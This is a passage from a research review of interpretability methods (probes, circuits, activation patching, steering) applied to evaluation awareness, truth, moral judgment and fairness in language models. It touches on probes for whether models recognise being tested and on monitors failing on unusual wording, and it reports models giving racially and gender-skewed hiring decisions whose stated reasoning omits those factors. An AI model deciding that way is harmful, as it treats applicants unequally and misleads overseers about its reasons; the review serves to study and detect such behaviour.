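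The choice of framings also affects conclusions about models. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between a model's size and its evaluation-awareness score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair of framings. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had reported correlations with opposite signs, and Noël's range includes both.

Noël's title goes somewhat further than the evidence about directions, though the evidence that scores depend on the framing is stronger. A cosine of 0.37 is well above what unrelated directions would give in a space with so many dimensions, and 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings. This common part could be a representation of being tested, or it could reflect vocabulary that the framings share. Noël does not claim that models lack such a representation. A probe can also remain useful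 when the direction changes. Tsatsos found that further training rotated a model's safe-to-unsafe prompt direction by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC of an unchanged probe on XSTest moved by less than 0.03.

Another problem is that the two classes in the test set behind these scores differ in wording. A classifier using only word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, helped by words such as "choice" in one class and "write" and "message" in the other. A widely used set of harmful and harmless instructions was just as easy to separate.

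Noël then checked how well a meaningless direction would score. For each pair of prompts behind a published direction, Noël chose at random which one to subtract from the other. The resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. They can score this high because the score is the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers. This means a meaningless direction is tested a few dozen times, can separate the classes in either order, and is scored only on its best result.

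### True statements in unfamiliar wording

When a probe fails on reworded text, it may have learned a cue from its training data, or the model may no longer hold the information in a form that any such probe could read. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested the second possibility by training new probes on the reworded text. They altered true and false statements by adding typos, inserting negations, translating them into French or Spanish, and rearranging them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, then measured how well the probes separated true from false within each altered set.

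They measured how unfamiliar a statement's wording was by its perplexity,

exp( −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *P*(*u*ᵢ | earlier tokens) )

where *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the statement's *N* tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

Truth became harder to read as perplexity rose, in four model families and on four datasets. The same decline appeared with a method that asks the model whether the statement is true and uses the probabilities it gives to the two answers. On exam questions, the decline remained even when Haller and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

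Haller and colleagues conclude that these models represent truth in a shallow way that depends on resemblance to their training text. The models may instead have had trouble understanding the altered statements. Someone who reads little Spanish will struggle to sort true Spanish sentences from false ones, but may still have a good concept of truth. A typo can also garble the one name that determines whether a statement is true. Researchers could test this by asking the model to restate each altered sentence in plain English. If it can, but probes still can't detect whether the sentence is true, Haller and colleagues' explanation becomes more convincing.

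Either explanation is a problem for anyone who needs a monitor to work on unusual text. The two have different implications for whether the model tracks truth, but the fall in AUROC doesn't distinguish between them.

### When the cue points the wrong way

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more favourable results, in a study of what a model needs to carry out a request. Each request had three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. Half of the training requests came from scenarios that each included all eight combinations of labels, so the topic of a scenario did not predict the labels.

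On ordinary test requests, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 94.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the best text-only classifier. Choo and colleagues then tested both methods on 220 requests with misleading wording. One request mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests that the model must look something up, but the number needed is already in the request. On these requests, the probes got all three labels right 60.5% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the best text-only classifier.

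The probes' lead grew from about 8 points to about 22 when the wording was misleading. If the probes were only counting words, one would expect their lead to shrink. Their accuracy still fell by a third, so misleading wording affected them too.

Much of the probes' success comes from the label for changing the world. On requests designed to mislead about this label, the probes were 97.3% accurate and the best text-only classifier 79.5%, a lead of about 18 points, compared with about 8 and 11 points on the other two labels. But Choo and colleagues count only the explicit verbs when assigning this label, so "find a hotel" is labelled as changing nothing even if the user plans to book a room. The label is therefore partly defined by wording.

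All three labels are also closer to rules than to standards, because written definitions settle most cases in advance. The study shows that a probe can track more than surface wording for such properties, but this is weaker evidence that probes for deception or harmfulness can do the same.

Choo and colleagues found that the probes did much better than the model itself, which got all three labels right only 68.0% of the time when asked directly with four examples. Wang and colleagues found the reverse for harmfulness. Part of the difference may be that Choo's probes learned the labelling conventions from 1,600 examples. Neither a probe nor a direct question reliably measures the upper limit of what a model represents.

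### Circuits that change with the template

Probes look at hidden states one layer at a time. Other researchers try to find the whole route from prompt to answer, called a circuit, which is a small set of attention heads, MLPs and connections that can reproduce the model's behaviour when the researcher ablates everything else. They usually measure its success by its faithfulness,

*f* = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(model) − *m*(nothing)]

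where *m* is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers, and "nothing" means that no component is left intact. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 reproduces the full gap.

The best-known circuit, found in the small model GPT-2, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its discoverers thought it removes any name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining name. The circuit seemed to keep working surprisingly well when the wording changed. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added "Mary was happy" to the prompt, so that both names occurred twice and the supposed method should have failed. The model still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time. New circuits fitted to this prompt and to a longer version used all the components of the original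 circuit and shared 92% and 85% of its connections, respectively.

However, the original circuit did better than the whole model on the new prompts, with a faithfulness of 1.29 on the first and 2.59 on the second. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which had cut off every name except the second "John" from the heads that detect repetition. Those heads could only suppress "John", which happened to be the right name to suppress. The circuit's success on the new wording was therefore partly an artefact of the test method.

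More recently, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tried a wider range of prompts in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, and tested each circuit on related variants. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

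Some of these variants change more than the wording. In 101 of the pairs, the task is to recall which object is in which box, and many of the variants change the number of boxes or which box the prompt asks about. One-way transfer is unsurprising there, because a circuit that can handle eight boxes may also handle two, but a circuit found using only two boxes may not handle eight. In all nine pairs from a task about continuing repeated sequences, the circuits transferred in both directions.

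Even the seven pairs that failed in both directions shared many connections. Their median overlap was 0.45, measured as shared connections divided by all the connections in either circuit. For two circuits of equal size, that is about 62% of each circuit's connections.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a sharper split when they tested how GPT-2 small chooses a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "The book on the table". The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task can be worded in countless ways. In one case, they patched a circuit taken from one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, and it encouraged singular verbs instead.

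Training models with most of their weights fixed at zero tends to produce smaller circuits, but it did not clearly help. Circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so each component may simply have been involved in more tasks.

### What a failed transfer means

Low overlap can depend on how researchers extract and compare circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from differently trained models on simple logical proofs. The circuits overlapped little when Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections, and much more when they compared the top ten attention heads. That higher overlap fell sharply when they broke ties between equally ranked heads at random. They compared models, not templates, but researchers comparing templates face the same choices. Wu and colleagues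 extracted a circuit from each prompt separately, while Rai and colleagues averaged over hundreds of prompts, so their overlap figures are not directly comparable.

Even when two circuits really differ, the model may still use a shared concept, because a circuit includes the steps that find the relevant words. If the subject comes first in one template and last in another, the model may need different heads to locate it but could still represent "singular" in the same way. Two circuits can also share many heads without sharing a concept, because some heads, such as one that copies names forward, are useful for many tasks.

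A researcher can look for a shared concept by patching the hidden state where the routes might meet. If the state that records "singular" under one template also produces singular verbs under the other, the model has a representation that works under both templates. A successful transfer still wouldn't show which concept the representation encodes, since a record of the clash between "worn" and "new" could transfer just as well between templates that both contain that clash.

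A standard such as deception takes several forms, so we should expect a model to recognise it in several ways. Separate circuits for false statements and for omissions could lead to a common judgment of deception, or they could be unrelated shortcuts that happen to produce the same word. If a circuit found on one template fails to transfer to another, either explanation remains possible. The failure is evidence against the claim that the circuit explains how the model recognises deception in general, and it gives developers a reason to test any intervention based on that circuit on wording that wasn't used to find it.

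## Interventions that separate moral judgment from the word "morally"

Interventions can separate a standard from a cue if the prompts vary the two independently. Liga and colleagues built such prompts for moral judgment. Their November 2026 study is the closest existing test of whether the parts of a model that produce a verdict respond to a standard or to the words around it. It covers 14 open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

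A model might continue the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". Activation patching easily finds attention heads that shift the answer from one towards the other. But the heads could be responding to the moral subject matter, the need to judge somebody's conduct, or the word "morally". These explanations make different predictions for prompts that have only some of these features.

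| If the heads respond to | Prompts ending in "is morally" | Prompts ending in "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | They matter more for cruelty than for bad manners | They matter more for cruelty than for bad manners |
| Any judgment of conduct | They matter equally for both | They matter equally for both |
| The word "morally" | They matter equally for both | They hardly matter |

### Pairs with and without the word

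The study uses 227 minimal pairs, each with a better and a worse version. In most pairs someone breaches a norm, but only some of these norms are moral.

| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
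| Evidence | 24 | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after steady rain or severe drought |

A language model drafted the candidate pairs. Five people then rated 242 of them without knowing which kind of norm each pair was meant to involve. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five raters chose the version intended to be better and at least four identified the intended kind of norm.

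Every prompt begins with two fixed sentences, which call a sunny day at the beach good and a flat tyre bad. The phrase comes next, and the prompt ends with either "is morally" or "is". The opening sentences encourage the model to continue with an evaluative word, which it would otherwise rarely do after "is" alone. The design is crossed, so moral phrases appear without "morally" and phrases about party manners appear with it.

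The researchers score each answer by adding up the model's probabilities for 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "good", and subtracting those for 14 negative ones:

*S* = *P*(positive words) − *P*(negative words)

The model's judgment of a pair is the gap between *S* for the better version and *S* for the worse one. With "morally" in the prompt, the median gap was 1.00 for moral pairs and 0.69 for other norms. Without it, the medians were 0.71 and 0.68. The word evidently widens the gap mainly for moral pairs, so the prompts without it give the fairer comparison.

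### Why the effects are shares

Liga and colleagues used an older set of 73 moral and 32 descriptive pairs to choose which heads to test. In each model they picked the ten heads whose average effect on the moral pairs most exceeded their average effect on the descriptive pairs, which they call the located heads.

The effect of head *h* on pair *i*, written *e*ᵢₕ, is the change in *S* when they patch that head's output from the better version into the worse one. They then divide its size by the total for all the heads in the model:

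shareᵢₕ = |*e*ᵢₕ| / Σₖ |*e*ᵢₖ|

Suppose a model has three heads, with effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 on a moral pair and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on an etiquette pair. The heads account for 50%, 25% and 25% of the total effect on both pairs, so none is specific to morality. All three would look moral if we compared only raw effects, because the model responds twice as strongly to the moral pair.

The main result is the located heads' average share on moral pairs divided by their average share on pairs about other norms. Before running the models on the new pairs, the researchers decided that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 would be too close to 1 to count the heads as specific to moral content.

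### The same heads for cruelty and bad manners

The ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96), so the located heads contribute about as much when a model judges manners or evidence as when it judges cruelty. They also don't depend on the word, since their share without it was still four to five times that of ten random heads. Of the three possibilities, these results best fit the one in which the heads respond to any judgment of conduct.

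This result is more convincing because Liga and colleagues selected the heads for their large effects on moral pairs, which should have pushed the ratio above 1 if it affected the ratio at all. The result is firmer for the 14 models together than for any one of them. A single model's interval lay entirely between 0.8 and 1.25 in only eight models with the word "morally" and in five without it.

Patching shows that a head can carry a difference between two prompts, but not that the model needs that head. To test this, the researchers also replaced the output of all ten heads with its average. With "morally" in the prompt, this removed a median of 23% of the gap on moral pairs and 28% on other norms. Without the word, the figures were 18% and 21%. Doing the same to ten random heads removed about 1% on average.

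The heads also matter for sentences beyond the researchers' own phrases. ETHICS is a benchmark of short everyday scenarios, such as training a dog to shake hands or smothering a crying baby. On 400 of them, removing the located heads reduced the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by a median of 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads. The models could still rank the scenarios fairly well, with the median AUROC falling only from 0.90 to 0.86 in one version of the prompt. Because every scenario concerns morality, this test can't show whether the heads matter more for moral judgments than for others.

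In another test, the models chose between the two versions, labelled A and B, so that the answer contained no evaluative word. Removing the located heads reduced the gap on moral pairs by a median of 24%, compared with 5% for random heads. But removing them had a larger effect than removing any of 20 random sets in only six of the 14 models. Part of what these heads do may therefore be tied to producing words like "good" and "wrong".

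### Features that follow the last word

The sparse autoencoders gave a very different result. Liga and colleagues used 14 of them, covering seven of the models, to find the features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. Someone reading only the prompts that activate these features might well label them "moral judgment".

On the new pairs, these features responded mainly to the word "morally". They were nearly as active on a description of a harvest that ended in "is morally" as on a moral phrase with the same ending. Across the 14 autoencoders, their activation on descriptive phrases was 70% to 99% of their activation on moral ones. Without the word, their activation on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of what it was with the word.

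Results with other endings support this interpretation. In the deeper layers, the features reached about four fifths of their usual activation when the prompt ended in "ethically", half when it ended in "socially" and a third when it ended in "logically". Opening the sentence with "Morally speaking" made hardly any difference. The features seem to respond to the word at the position where the researchers measured them, and most strongly to a moral word.

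In an earlier comparison on the older prompts, many more features separated moral prompts from neutral ones than separated moral prompts from prompts about other norms. The prompts' endings could explain this even if the features don't encode norms in general, because both kinds of norm prompt always ended in "is morally", while most neutral prompts ended in "is typically". When the researchers swapped the endings in one model, average activation rose from 0.001 to 0.096 on neutral prompts and fell from 0.150 to 0.007 on moral prompts.

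This is strong evidence about the features and weak evidence about the models, because the autoencoders miss most of what matters here. If *d* is the difference between the hidden states of the two versions of a pair, and *d̂* is the same difference after the autoencoder has rebuilt both, the researchers measure how much of it survives by

*R*² = 1 − |*d* − *d̂*|² / |*d*|²

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a score below zero is worse than assuming that the two versions don't differ. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 autoencoders scored below zero, so the models could hold a good deal of moral information that these features don't capture.

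### Telling which norm is at stake

The models can tell moral matters from other matters. Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences and then prompts ending in "is a matter of". For 81% to 92% of the prompts, of the words for the five kinds of norm, the models gave the highest probability to the one the annotators had chosen. Random guessing would match the annotators 20% of the time.

This ability doesn't depend only on topic. The researchers also wrote "twins" that share a scenario, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, which is mainly a moral matter, and driving off without fastening your own, which is mainly a matter of prudence. A classifier trained on the main pairs identified the moral twin about 90% of the time.

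However, the information has little influence on the verdict. In the eight smallest models, the researchers removed the direction associated with moral words from one layer's hidden state, or replaced it with another norm's direction. This reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the models, and the gap on other pairs by less or not at all. Some neurons also seemed specific to morality, since removing a few hundred of them reduced the moral gap by 5% to 9% in four Llama models. But on the twins, the same neurons mattered almost equally for the child's seatbelt and the driver's own. They seem to respond to the kind of situation more than the kind of norm.

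Other researchers have drawn a stronger conclusion from the fact that models distinguish moral matters. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They computed a direction for each of five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, using breaches of social convention as a control. Adding these directions to the hidden states shifted the models' moral answers predictably, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the models have a structured moral geometry. This fits the "is a matter of" results, but it doesn't show that a model judges cruelty by a different process from the one it uses for rudeness. In the smaller models of the later study, the process seems to be largely the same.

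Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained separate probes for six moral concerns and found that their directions had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The moral probes seem to share something, but each learned to separate moral sentences from neutral ones, so what they share could be evaluation in general or, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, emotional salience. Probes for rudeness or recklessness would make a better comparison.

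### How a general head comes to look moral

Liga and colleagues also show that the most obvious test could easily have led them to report a moral circuit. This test compares each head's raw effect on moral pairs with its raw effect on control pairs. It finds a significant difference for 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B, and for 47% to 100% of heads in the base models (those without instruction tuning). Few people would believe that most of a model is devoted to morality, but if a researcher reported only the top few heads, readers would be less likely to notice the same mistake. Expressing effects as shares removes the part of the difference that all heads have in common.

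The choice of control pairs matters as much. The original controls described things like the weather, ended in phrases such as "is typically" and used different answer words from the moral pairs. Averaged over all the heads in Llama-3.2-1B, the raw effect on moral pairs was 2.25 times the effect on these controls. The ratio fell to 1.03 when the researchers instead used pairs about other norms, with the same ending and answer words as the moral pairs. They attribute the higher original ratio to the different ending, but the answer words and descriptive content of the controls changed too, so this comparison can't separate the three.

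Comparing shares and matching controls doesn't prevent selection errors. In the same model, 210 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger share on the older moral pairs than on pairs about other norms with the same ending. But any two sets of pairs will divide their effects among the heads somewhat differently, so heads chosen for their large shares on one set will tend to have larger shares on that set. The researchers therefore chose ten heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same for the other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads chosen on moral pairs had shares 1.04 times as large on moral pairs as on other norms, and those chosen on other norms had shares 1.01 times as large on other norms as on moral pairs. Without the word, the ratios were 0.99 and 1.12. Neither version of the prompt gave any sign of special moral heads.

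A search for "deception heads" could go wrong in all these ways. If a researcher used the seller prompts to find heads, compared their raw effects with those on prompts about the weather, and reported results on the same seller prompts, almost any large head might pass as a deception head.

### Mostly clear cases

The annotators agreed almost completely about which version of each pair was better, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.977 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed less about the kind of norm (0.738) and much less about how much worse the worse version was (0.335). The researchers dropped 15 pairs because a second norm seemed as relevant as the intended one. They dropped none because of disagreement about which version was better.

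Dropping those pairs was right for this comparison, because a remark that is both cruel and rude can't separate morality from manners. But the remaining pairs are mostly core cases that take little judgment, such as whether it is better to comfort a child or mock one. Some of the older pairs used to find the heads were harder, such as lying to save innocent lives versus lying to save face, though the better version is still obvious. The study therefore can't show whether the same heads would carry a verdict that depends on weighing a harm against a benefit, as in test (d), or on a contested reading of the facts.

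The annotators were five non-specialists who speak English as a second language. Their judgments seem good enough for phrases this simple, but their background would matter more for contested ones. The head results pool honesty and fairness with harm, consent, property and loyalty, so they provide no separate evidence about deception or unfairness.

All 14 models are small by current standards, and they completed raw text instead of answering in a conversation. The pattern looks much the same from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, which is mildly reassuring, but a much larger model could still have more specialised parts.

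Even if the shares are equal, a head might carry moral information on moral pairs and etiquette information on etiquette pairs. Liga and colleagues partly address this by computing the average difference between acceptable and unacceptable versions separately for moral pairs and for other norms. The two directions were similar, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.94. Adding one combined direction shifted verdicts on moral, other-norm and descriptive pairs in all 14 models. The models seem to represent "better" and "worse" in much the same way across norms.

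### The best probe is not the best way to steer

A natural way to test whether a model uses what a probe finds is to steer the model along the probe's direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show why this can mislead. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using a family of directions

*w* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δμ

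Here Δμ is the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes, Σ describes how widely hidden states vary within a class, and *I* is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, *w* is the difference of averages. As λ shrinks, *w* gives less weight to directions in which the hidden states are noisy.

Suppose true and false statements differ by one unit along each of two perpendicular directions, but the variance within each class is 9 along one and 1 along the other. With λ at zero, the probe's weights are in the proportion 1/9 to 1. This weighting classifies the statements best, but it gives the noisier direction little weight. If the model's answer depends mainly on that direction, a push along the probe's direction will barely change the answer.

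Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. But for truthfulness, the best probe's direction steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of averages. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of averages than the direction that probed best.

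The size of the gap depends on the concept, and the difference of averages is not always the best choice. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of averages, and a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

If steering along a probe's direction fails, the model may still use the information, because the researcher may have pushed in the wrong direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) lists several fields where others have found information that a probe can read but steering doesn't reliably exploit. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the reverse. Adding a vector made a Llama model name countries' capitals with 88% accuracy, but applying the model's own output step to its intermediate hidden states recovered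 the answer only about 6% of the time.

Successful steering needs checking too, especially on uncertain cases. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards admitting they didn't know an answer. On wrong answers the models gave inconsistently, this raised the rate of abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points, while a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 1 to 9 points. On wrong answers the models gave consistently, the intended direction added only 2 to 5 points. When answers are nearly tied, almost any intervention can change the result. In contested cases of deception, a changed verdict would therefore mean little unless random directions were tested as well.

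### What an intervention leaves aliased

Interventions can show which heads affect a model's preference, which decoding can't. Liga and colleagues trained a classifier to read the kind of norm from what the located heads add to the hidden state. Without "morally" in the prompt, its median accuracy was 83%, and it was just as accurate on the output of ten random heads. But removing the located heads reduced the models' preference by about a fifth, while removing the random heads barely changed it.

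Changing a model's output by intervening on a component doesn't identify the mechanism behind that output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing a layer changes how often the model refuses, a researcher may conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of request. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Researchers can estimate a component's effect, which is a well-defined quantity, but the location of a mechanism isn't one, because several sets of causes may each be enough to produce the behaviour.

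Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions under which an intervention supports their explanation. For patching, they list three: that the chosen components include every causal route, that patching doesn't switch on a dormant route, and that the measured output reflects the property of interest. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, but they picked the papers by hand, so this is not an estimate for the whole field.

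The moral-judgment study does only moderately well by this list. Most of the preference survives removal of the ten located heads, so they are not the whole route, and Liga and colleagues describe them as only a core of the circuit. The weaker results for choices between A and B raise some doubt about whether the probabilities of evaluative words fully capture the models' judgments. The study also does not rule out dormant routes.

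Aliasing would remain even if all three assumptions were met. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method can recover their combination but neither one separately.

Something similar happened with the located heads, which carried about a fifth more of the effect on pairs about non-moral norms than on descriptive pairs. This looked like a modest response to norms as such, but the descriptive pairs were all about things, while the others were about what people do. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote 66 more pairs in which something good or bad merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing a village raffle. Language models checked these pairs in place of the annotators and kept 58. On these, the located heads carried the same share of the effect as on pairs about non-moral norms when the prompt left out "morally", but a share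 about halfway between those for non-moral norms and descriptive pairs when it included the word.

The heads therefore seem to respond to what is good or bad for someone, whether or not anybody has done wrong. They might even respond only to how pleasant the words are, since in many of the pairs the better version also has the pleasanter word, such as "comforting" rather than "mocking" or "winning" rather than "losing". The researchers wrote 80 pairs that differ only in neutral words such as "with" and "without", but they used the 73 that passed the language models' check to test neurons, not the located heads. Patching those heads on pairs where the better conduct has the harsher word, such as scolding a friend for driving drunk versus congratulating him on it, would help separate evaluation from tone.

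## Studies of fairness and unequal treatment

Liga and colleagues pooled fairness with other moral concerns, so evidence about fairness itself has to come from other studies. Researchers most often use "fairness" to mean that a model treats people of different races or genders alike, but it can also mean the topic of a sentence or a preference for equal shares. None of these is the legal standard, which depends on whether an injury is substantial, whether consumers could reasonably avoid it, and whether benefits offset it.

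### Matched résumés

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview applicants for IT jobs. They used 111 real résumés and varied the applicant's name and pronouns to signal race and gender. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups with otherwise identical résumés.

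The gap was close to zero when the prompt contained little more than the résumé and a warning not to discriminate, but it returned when the researchers added details that a real employer might include. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points when the prompt included Meta's name, office locations and description of its culture. The gap for an open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11. The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, even after the researchers removed Meta's remarks about diversity.

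Asking the models to reason briefly before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers found no mention of race or gender in the models' reasoning, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent identity.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the hidden states of four open models. Using a separate set of artificial scenarios, they computed a direction *u* from the difference between the average hidden states for two groups, such as Black and White people. During the résumé task, they replaced each hidden state *h* with

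*h*′ = *h* − (*u·h* − *b*)*u*

where *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along *u*. If White applicants average 2 along the race direction and Black applicants average 6, the edit puts every applicant at 4. The researchers did this for both race and gender, at every token and layer. The gaps fell to below 2.5 points in every test, and typically below 1. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

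The edit also worked when the only sign of race was an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard University. The researchers had not used colleges to find the direction, so this is good evidence that the direction tracks race and not just particular names. But it doesn't show that the model represents unfairness, which is a property of the decision rather than the applicant. A model could decide without using race and have no representation of why using it would be unfair.

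### What equal rates leave out

The hiring study tests whether a model gives the same résumé the same answer whatever name is on it. Anyone can check this without deciding what is fair, so the test is more like a speed limit than a duty to drive reasonably. People who disagree about whether favouring Black applicants is unfair or makes up for unfairness elsewhere would still measure the same gap in the model's answers.

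Like other rules, this one misses some cases. A model that rejected every résumé with an odd number of lines would pass because it treats all the groups alike. The edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate from 53.5% to 67.0% in the realistic setting. That is more than one would expect from closing gaps of this size, and the measure doesn't show whether the extra interviews went to suitable people.

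In consumer law, a practice can be unfair without any disparity between groups, as International Harvester's silence about the fuel hazard was.

Other researchers have looked for disparities that don't show up in decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or White. The model approved about 27% of each group. They took the average difference between the hidden states for the two groups and added 40 times that difference to the middle layers. This turned nearly all of 32 approvals for White-associated names into denials. They conclude that checking outputs is not enough, because a model can make equal decisions while retaining information about race that could change them.

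This is a useful warning, but the push was very large. The average difference was about 1% of the size of a hidden state, so multiplying it by 40 gave a push of about 40%. A disturbance that large might cause denials for other reasons. The control used differences between names associated with the same race. These had much less effect, but they were also much smaller, so multiplying them by 40 gave a weaker push. Steering mainly affected applicants with Black-associated names in Qwen2.5, and it did not reliably change decisions in Llama 3.1. Even if the direction represents race, it might not represent a judgment that a refusal is unfair.

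### When unequal treatment is fair

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying fairness as a standard, because the right answer depends on context. One question asks whether there should be an effort to increase the share of Black Americans, White Americans or neither among college teachers, and another asks the same about sewing machine operators. The intended answers are Black Americans for teachers, because they are underrepresented in that job, and neither for machine operators. These answers depend on employment statistics, but people disagree about whether underrepresentation justifies such an effort.

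In the proposed method, the model first chooses between the words "liberty" (treat the groups alike) and "difference" (treat them differently), then answers the question. To find the neurons involved, the researchers supplied either the right word or the wrong one and picked the neurons whose activity changed most. Disabling 100 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy by about 14 percentage points where different treatment was justified and by about 20 points where it was not. Disabling random neurons reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

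Zhang and colleagues take this as causal evidence of circuits that support the two principles. But only the supplied word changed, so the neurons may just represent that word. Disabling them would then stop the model from using the hint, and accuracy would fall in the same way. The ally and rival game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* avoids a similar problem by changing which letter stands for which value from prompt to prompt. The same could be done with the two principles.

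The models also seem not to have distinguished the contexts well. "Difference" is the correct answer to half the questions, but Llama 3 8B chose it at least 98.9% of the time in every part of the benchmark. On the job questions, the two-step method raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 76.8% to 89.7% where a difference was justified, but its overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 51.9%. The method seems to have made the model more likely to favour a group, but no better at identifying when it should.

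### Fairness as a subject

Other studies look for fairness as one of several moral concerns. Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes covering fairness, care, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each concern had 40 pairs of sentences, 32 for training and 8 for testing. Claude generated candidate pairs from handwritten examples, matching each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic.

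In the smallest model, the fairness probe classified at least 15 of the 16 test sentences correctly at every layer. It got all 16 right at the first layer, where the model has done little to combine the words, so vocabulary alone may have been enough to classify them. The probe also learned to separate sentences about fairness from neutral ones, rather than unfair acts from fair ones, so it could respond the same way to a student who cheats and a student who refuses to.

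Reblitz-Richardson was mainly interested in how the six directions relate to one another. Their cosines would be close to 1 if the model had only a general detector for moral content, and close to 0 if the concerns were unrelated. The average was 0.26, which suggests that the directions are distinct but have something in common. Probes for non-moral properties, such as tense and sentiment, had an average cosine near 0, but it rose to 0.53 when they all used the same pool of neutral sentences. A poor choice of neutral sentences can therefore create a shared component by itself. The moral probes avoided this problem by using separate matched sentences.

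The directions transferred well to longer descriptions of moral dilemmas, ranking the moral text above the neutral text in more than 90% of pairs. They agreed less with new directions that Reblitz-Richardson computed from 30 vignettes, which other researchers had written and tested on people. The new fairness direction had a cosine of 0.14 with the original one. That is well above chance for unrelated directions, but the moral directions all overlap, so a loyalty direction might have matched just as well. Reblitz-Richardson compared each concern only with itself across the two datasets, which doesn't rule this out.

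Yu and colleagues used a better control, breaches of social convention. They tested their fairness direction on Reddit posts labelled by people for moral concern, and it separated the fairness posts from the others with modest success. They measured the effects of steering with a questionnaire about moral values, but a model can rate fairness as very important and still be bad at recognising an unfair contract.

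An exploratory forum post describes a similar attempt with legal principles. The author had Claude score 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases on how far each opinion relied on free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism and privacy, then tried to predict these scores from open models' hidden states after the models had processed the facts of each case. For most of the instruction-tuned models, the predictions beat those from shuffled scores more than 99% of the time.

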